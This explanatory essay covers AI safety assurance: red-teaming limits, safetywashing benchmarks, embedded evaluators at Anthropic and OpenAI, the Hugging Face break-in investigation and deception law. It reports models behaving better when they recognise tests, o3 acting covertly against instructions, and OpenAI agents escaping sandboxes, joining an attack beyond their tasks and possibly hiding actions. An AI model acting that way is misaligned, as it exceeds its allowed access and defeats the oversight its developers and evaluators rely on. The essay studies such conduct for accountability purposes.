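In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six public cases of red-teaming and a large body of research to see how people were using the term. The exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what the company did with the results. Their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues considered red-teaming valuable, but thought that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

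Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advised starting from what a system can do and where people will use it, and warned against treating red-teaming as benchmarking. In one product, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, unrelated to the model's answers. A team that only typed prompts into the model and read its replies could have missed it.

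*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues, found that most of the effort still went into finding flaws in individual models, with too little attention to the systems and people around them. A customer therefore learns very little from the phrase "we red-teamed the model", which could describe months of work by specialists with access to the whole product or an afternoon of typing offensive prompts.

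### When ordinary progress looks like safety progress

Benchmarks are easier to repeat than red-teaming because every model gets the same questions. But a higher score on a "safety benchmark" may only mean that the model is more capable in general. Ren and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 paper on safetywashing.

First, they collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. This single capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the scores.

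They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the second and third models are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and zero means neither ranking helps predict the other.

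The correlation between capability and safety scores was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. It was much weaker for a test of social bias. For a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, it was close to −0.9, because more capable models knew more of the dangerous material.

The study's results on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how a benchmark can mix safety with capability. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and each always states exactly that level of confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

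- 60% model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- 90% model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A model that becomes more accurate without becoming better calibrated can get a lower, and therefore better, Brier score, so it appears to have improved on a safety measure. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score was closely tied to capability, whereas a measure of calibration alone was not.

A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability makes safety-washing easy. Suppose a company trains a larger model, its score on a truthfulness test rises from 60 to 75, and the company credits its safety research. If equally capable models typically score 74, probably at most one of the 15 points comes from anything special the company did for safety. Users still benefit from the other 14, and the company may truthfully say that the model is more accurate, but it shouldn't present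 those points as evidence that safety is keeping up with capability.

Companies tend to improve capabilities and safety training at the same time, so the correlation in the study doesn't prove that one causes the other. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

### What later work found

The organizers of the Gray Swan competition found little relationship between a model's capability and how well the agent built on it resisted attack, which supports the idea that some kinds of safety don't come automatically with capability. Other work has questioned the benchmarks themselves. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), led by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Without such tests, a reader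 can't tell whether a small improvement is due to chance.

A more serious problem is that models can recognize tests. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

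The same problem affected an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive people. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also behaved better when it thought it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test awareness among the reasons why outsiders should see more than a finished model. It also argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development.

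### What an outside assessor needs

To do more than run a few tests before release, an assessor needs access to the company's records, systems and staff, the expertise to interpret the evidence, and the freedom to publish the findings. If a finding is bad enough, someone independent of the company must be able to stop the work.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed partly because different people had these things. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. The airworthiness rules forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated a software malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called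 the result catastrophic.

According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, four Boeing employees who were authorized to act for the FAA knew about that test and did not tell the agency. These employees had the access and expertise the FAA lacked, but Boeing paid their salaries. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA had the power to ground the plane but did so only after a faulty sensor had triggered the software on two flights and both had crashed.

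The FAA has to delegate some checks because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself. Delegation can work, but the people doing the checking need protection from the company and a reliable way to report problems to someone who can act on them.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He cited the banking industry, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made the same comparison in October and announced that a team from METR had started. It said evaluators should have no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

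METR sent six people to Anthropic, which gave them equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their reports.

The lack of a veto over publication is a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but publication depended on the company's goodwill.

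A company's right to redact can also limit what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and speeding up rivals would work against the purpose of a safety assessment. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

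METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

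In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He wrote that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

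Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that it will approve whatever it sees. Money is also less of a worry, because METR doesn't take payment from companies for these assessments and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave.

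Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

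### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise by pledging employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each organization.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, both during training and when used inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. The review could be useful because a company may trust a flawed test for years, but the review won't show whether OpenAI acts on the results.

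The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, OpenAI could advertise an outside assessment while the assessors kept quiet about what they hadn't been allowed to see.

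NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to give assessors much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the program because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had let them in without being forced to. Both reactions seem fair. Four specialist teams may learn more about particular questions than one general team would, but it would be misleading to call their access "employee-level".

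Neither company's arrangement is much like bank supervision:

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed topics, for fixed periods | The bank's records, by law |
| Publication | Public reports; the company can redact but not veto | Public reports; the company can redact and ask for delays | Findings about individual banks are mostly confidential |
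| Power to stop | None | None | Their agency can order changes or restrict the bank's business |
| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not the bank |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, which counts in Anthropic's favor. An examiner's findings matter mainly because her agency can act on them, though it may act too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, three times the average for similar banks.

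### Levels of assurance

Readers need some way to distinguish a six-week review of one set of tests from a thorough inspection of a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly assess a particular system.
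- At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume still less. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving toward AAL-2. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests covers too little of the company to qualify by itself.

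The term "AI Assurance Level" (AAL) is as easy to misread as "AI Safety Level". An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's model was dangerous, so a company that advertised its "AAL-2 model" would be safety-washing.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Companies shouldn't be able to choose an auditor because it is lenient, and an audit should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that monitors cover every use of a model would expire if the company gave the model to new contractors without monitoring them. These rules are sensible but need enforcement, and the paper proposes a body that would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

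Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a company ran its monitors, but not whether it has kept the risk "very low" if nobody knows how to measure it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work.

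Her argument is strongest for the risks that nobody can yet estimate. Auditors could already check more ordinary claims, such as who has access to a model or which safeguards are switched on. An audit might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Publishing the evidence is also difficult in practice. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came out six weeks after Cotra's essay, with most of the best evidence removed.

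### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to investigate. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) in August. Air accident inquiries are the obvious model for such work, and comparing the two shows how far an investigation can go when the company being investigated invites it.

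International rules give air accident investigators a legal right to unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders, and in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can also issue subpoenas. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for access to evidence. The company first planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, though most lacked a small part of the agent's activity and some seemed to be cut off early. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

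That was generous for a company under no obligation. But the investigators couldn't run experiments on the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyze it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes judged the behavior they were reviewing too charitably. The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the agents had lied.

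Their mandate was much narrower than an accident investigator's. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. They didn't cover how this behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

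The NTSB can follow the evidence back to decisions made years before a crash. After the 737 MAX accidents, it examined Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react and recommended that the FAA change how manufacturers test such assumptions. The closest equivalent for OpenAI would have been to ask what in training led hundreds of agents to join an attack they recognized as outside their assigned tasks.

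Publication differed less from air accident practice. The investigators published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune, and about six weeks after the attack ended. A full air accident report often takes a year or more. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. But the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Air accident investigators also withhold some material. The NTSB, for instance, may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording but not the recording itself.

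The NTSB can't ground a plane either, but it makes recommendations to the FAA, which decides whether to act on them. Wijk and colleagues had no such agency to report to, and they needed to stay on good terms with the company they were investigating. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They disclosed that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because an airline can't decide whether its next crash is investigated. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they hid a serious finding.

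## When a safety claim is legally misleading

The Hugging Face break-in also led to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it controlled the models it was testing. A judge in such a case applies the law of deception, which depends mainly on what ordinary people take a claim to mean and only indirectly on what engineers mean by it.

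### The elements of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national regulator of advertising in the United States, set out the usual American test in a 1983 policy statement. An advertiser deceives people if three things are true:

- It says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would probably misunderstand.
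- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

State laws differ in detail, but many state courts follow the FTC's approach. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, and it presumes that claims about safety are material. Most disputes about safety claims are therefore about what a reasonable person would understand the claims to mean.

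The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. In its statement, it warns that accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company that announced a "safety case" and redefined the term on page 40 would therefore have a weak defense if customers hadn't read the definition. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it. The same announcement, if aimed at nuclear inspectors, could deceive them even if it wouldn't deceive the general public.

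California's false advertising law covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were misleading. The "should have known" standard is close to the carelessness that makes "safety-washing" a fair accusation. The state's Unfair Competition Law can apply even if the company wasn't careless.

Advertising laws can apply to claims in a company's blog posts as well as its advertisements. Nike answered critics of its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to universities. In 2002, California's Supreme Court held that these could count as commercial speech, which is subject to the advertising laws. Nike settled before a court decided whether its statements were false.

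### Fact and puffery

Puffery is a boast too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on, so the law does not treat it as deceptive. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Less is More" in advertisements for grass seed was puffery. It did not treat the claim that the grass needed 50% less mowing as puffery, because a test could show that claim to be wrong. The case was a dispute between competitors, but courts draw the same line in consumer cases.

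"We have guardrails" is a factual claim, but a very small one, because even a written instruction to the model can count as a guardrail. A plaintiff would have to show that it implied more, and the surrounding words would matter. On a page for parents, next to a promise that teenagers can use the chatbot safely, it probably implies that the guardrails work reasonably well for teenagers. The company should have evidence of that before it publishes the page, because the FTC requires a reasonable basis for objective claims.

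A company can face legal action for advertising "industry-leading protections", even though the phrase sounds more like puffery. In 2014, the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber over its safety claims, including one that its background checks on drivers were "industry-leading". The checks did not use fingerprints, while those on taxi drivers in many cities did. Uber settled in 2016 for up to $25 million, so no court ruled on whether the phrase was unlawful, but prosecutors thought it specific enough to sue over.

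A claim of "99 percent safe output" is not puffery, because anyone with the test data can check it. The legal question is what it leads people to believe. Someone who thinks it means that the filters catch 99% of harmful images may be badly wrong, as the figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show. The claim could also make a product look worse than it is, because if the test prompts were written to produce unsafe images, an ordinary customer will probably see far fewer than one in a hundred. A court might need a consumer survey to find out which mistake people make.

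The FTC has acted against an accuracy claim that did not match how people used the product. In 2025, it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing found it right only 53% of the time on general text. According to the FTC, Workado had built the detector mainly for academic writing. The company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

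### Tesla's Autopilot

The closest precedent for a borrowed engineering term is "Autopilot", Tesla's name for software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Elon Musk said in 2020 that Tesla had "literally" named it after the aviation term. An aircraft autopilot can hold course and altitude, but pilots must still supervise it, so the comparison is technically quite good.

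In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers into thinking the cars could drive themselves. Tesla's website told drivers that they had to supervise the car, but the DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not correct the misleading impression.

After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed with the DMV. She found "Autopilot" misleadingly ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving Capability" false, and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings that December, but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin.

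Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In January 2026, it stopped offering Autopilot as a package in the United States and Canada. In February, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding that it advertised falsely.

People who knew the engineering meaning of "Autopilot" were the least likely to misunderstand it. A pilot would expect to keep watching, while a driver who had never flown a plane might not. By contrast, experts are more likely than other people to be misled by "safety case". An AI company therefore can't defend a term just by showing that it fits the engineering definition. Critics who show that a term doesn't fit that definition must still show what the company's audience understood to win a consumer case.

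Enforcement can also be slow. Tesla had been selling cars with Autopilot for about seven years when the DMV filed its accusations, and the decision came more than three years later.

### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive, so what the states say about them is still allegation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts under consumer protection law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings, according to giga.law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT*.

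The first months of the case were spent deciding which court should hear it. It was in federal court by July, and the state asked to have it returned to state court. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had agreed. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent guardrails. The state also wants to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. The attorney general's summary began, "Stop calling it safe." A judge who granted that request would have to decide what OpenAI could still say. OpenAI would presumably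 have to stop saying "ChatGPT is safe", but "ChatGPT refuses most requests for bomb-making instructions" might be true and useful to a parent.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, wanted each state to be able to use its own consumer fraud law. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, leads with the accusation that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety.

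In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Bird contrasts OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe with allegations that it gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings, which is a different complaint. A state could show that ChatGPT had hurt children without showing that OpenAI had misled their parents. To prove deception, the state would need to identify what OpenAI told parents, or misleadingly left out, and show that a reasonable parent would have misunderstood.

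OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack", and that no system can be perfect. The second phrase matters legally because it makes the claim easier to test. Someone could list the protections and check which other chatbots have them. Levy (2026) adds in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18, and has safeguards to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm and violent content.

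Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information. Even if judges accept both arguments, the states could sue over what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT.

### California's suit

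California's case is the closest to a dispute about engineering claims. The state began investigating the Hugging Face break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says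 OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A court can test some of these claims against OpenAI's logs, which should show whether monitors were running and whether anyone responded to an alert. But the state also needs the exact wording of OpenAI's promises. "We test in a secure environment" could mean that escape is unlikely or that it is impossible, and a single escape would disprove only the second.

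Materiality may be harder to establish than in the cases about teenagers. Parents care whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, but few people choose a chatbot for the strength of its developer's sandboxes. However, a business that gives OpenAI access to its computer systems might care a great deal about them.

California may not need to prove deception to win, because its Unfair Competition Law also covers unfair and unlawful conduct. The state is also suing for public nuisance, which concerns danger to the community and doesn't require a false statement.

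*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. That could persuade a judge that an injunction is less necessary, but it can't show that an assurance OpenAI gave in the spring was true at the time.

### Rules that require safety statements

Deception law applies mostly to statements a company makes voluntarily. Newer laws require AI developers to make safety statements, and some also require them to do what they have written. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

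SB 53 bans two kinds of false or misleading statements: those about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and how it manages that risk, and those about whether a large developer is following its own framework. Both bans apply only to material statements and exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside this definition, so it would have to be challenged under the consumer laws.

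New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
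| Starts to apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Misleading statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk or following the framework | A similar ban | Fines for misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
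| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The safety chapter of the EU code calls for the most engineering work. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the safety margins and the conditions that would invalidate this explanation, which are similar to the defeaters in a safety case. It therefore contains much of what a safety case does. But developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the public may see only a summary.

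Enforcement has barely begun. California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53, New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months. In February 2026, the Midas Project made an early allegation under SB 53, arguing that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes its own rule unclearly can point to the ambiguity when it is accused of breaking that rule.

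### What a listed company tells investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the investors who bought them also gained a right to sue over its safety statements. If the registration statement for a share offering contains a material falsehood, or omits something needed to keep it from misleading, investors who bought those shares can generally sue the company without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, private investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Statements outside financial filings, such as those in a system card or a Risk Report, could also count as misleading if they reached investors and mattered to the value of the shares.

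The Securities and Exchange Commission charged Boeing and its former chief executive with misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. After the plane's first crash, in 2018, Boeing assured the public that it was as safe as any plane that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified a safety problem in its flight-control software. In 2022, Boeing settled for $200 million and the former chief executive for $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

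Companies usually protect themselves by listing what could go wrong. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of nonprofits suing five AI developers quotes Anthropic as telling investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. After such a warning, a shareholder would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had hidden the general danger.

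A general warning doesn't excuse concealing a specific problem. For example, a company could mislead investors by warning that its safety filters might fail when it already knows they have been off for months. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a similar claim against Facebook. The company had warned that users' data could be misused, and the investors alleged that it already had been.

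However, securities law protects investors, and the public benefits only indirectly. A company has no general duty to disclose every important fact, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule. A danger that would hurt many people but hardly affect the company's value might not be material to shareholders.

### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

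These laws may discourage the most useful safety statements, because specific statements are easier to challenge than vague ones. A published miss rate can be proved wrong more easily than a claim to be "industry-leading", which may pass as puffery. A framework that says the company "will" pause is also much easier to breach than one that says it "may consider" pausing. Similarly, some companies keep quiet about their climate targets to avoid accusations of greenwashing, a practice critics call greenhushing.

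Some plaintiffs make this worry more serious by using companies' frankness against them. The nonprofits quote warnings by the developers' executives that AI could cause a catastrophe, and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite those warnings as grounds for the court to stop the companies. Florida likewise argues in its motion that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed the kind of restraint the state wants. A cautious lawyer might conclude that executives should stop talking about danger.

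Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that good records can reduce a developer's liability. American judges decide negligence partly by what was reasonable, and a company that documented its reasons can present them as evidence. Staying silent or following common practice may not protect a company. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of a tugboat liable for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one. Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that nuclear operators with thorough governance records face less liability. AI companies don't yet have similar evidence from their own cases.

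Failing to warn of a danger can also be illegal, even when it isn't deceptive. In 1984, the FTC decided that International Harvester had engaged in an unfair practice, though not a deceptive one, by failing to warn farmers properly that the fuel caps on its tractors could release a jet of burning gasoline. An AI company that knew of a serious, hidden danger to its users and didn't warn them could face a similar charge, even if it had never called its product safe.

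The objection is therefore stronger against suits that punish candid warnings than against suits over false assurances. SB 53 reduces the incentive to stay silent by requiring publication and protecting reasonable statements made in good faith. But it sets no standard for how specific a framework must be, so a company can comply with a vague one. It also wouldn't require OpenAI to publish miss rates for its image filters, because few of the images those filters are meant to block could cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. If publishing those rates mainly gave plaintiffs something to quote, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to advise against it.

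## How to tell assurance from publicity

A hospital choosing a chatbot has to judge the maker's safety claims without waiting for a court to decide whether they are misleading. It needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system meets its safety requirements. Publicity can make people just as confident without that evidence. Nine questions can help a buyer tell the two apart. They draw on two ideas: safety work is good evidence only if it could have revealed a problem, and a commitment is informative only if a careless company would be reluctant to make it.

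### Safety work that could not have found a problem

GS Yuasa made the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787. It scanned every one for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than one in 100. In January 2013, batteries failed on two of the planes, and one caught fire. Investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show debris or wrinkles. They also took apart batteries already in service and found many defects.

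In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people more confidence than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. (Evidence is probative if it helps to prove or disprove something.) The battery scans are one of their examples.

A short calculation shows what was wrong with the scans. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a battery is sound. If the scan passes every sound battery and only 5% of defective ones, a pass should make her more confident:

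0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4%

But if the scan passes every defective battery too, a pass should leave her confidence unchanged:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 90%

When a battery passes a safety test, the value of that pass depends on how often a bad battery would have failed. A company that reports only how many tests its AI model passed leaves out how often an unsafe model would have failed them.

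Rae and Alexander's formal definition requires that the work did not change what decision-makers believed. They chose this because people can usually tell only afterwards whether a belief about safety was correct. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a good test of a safe system, since such a test confirms what everyone rightly thought. Elsewhere they suggest a better criterion, which is whether work that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed danger if there had been any. An engineer can apply that criterion before an accident.

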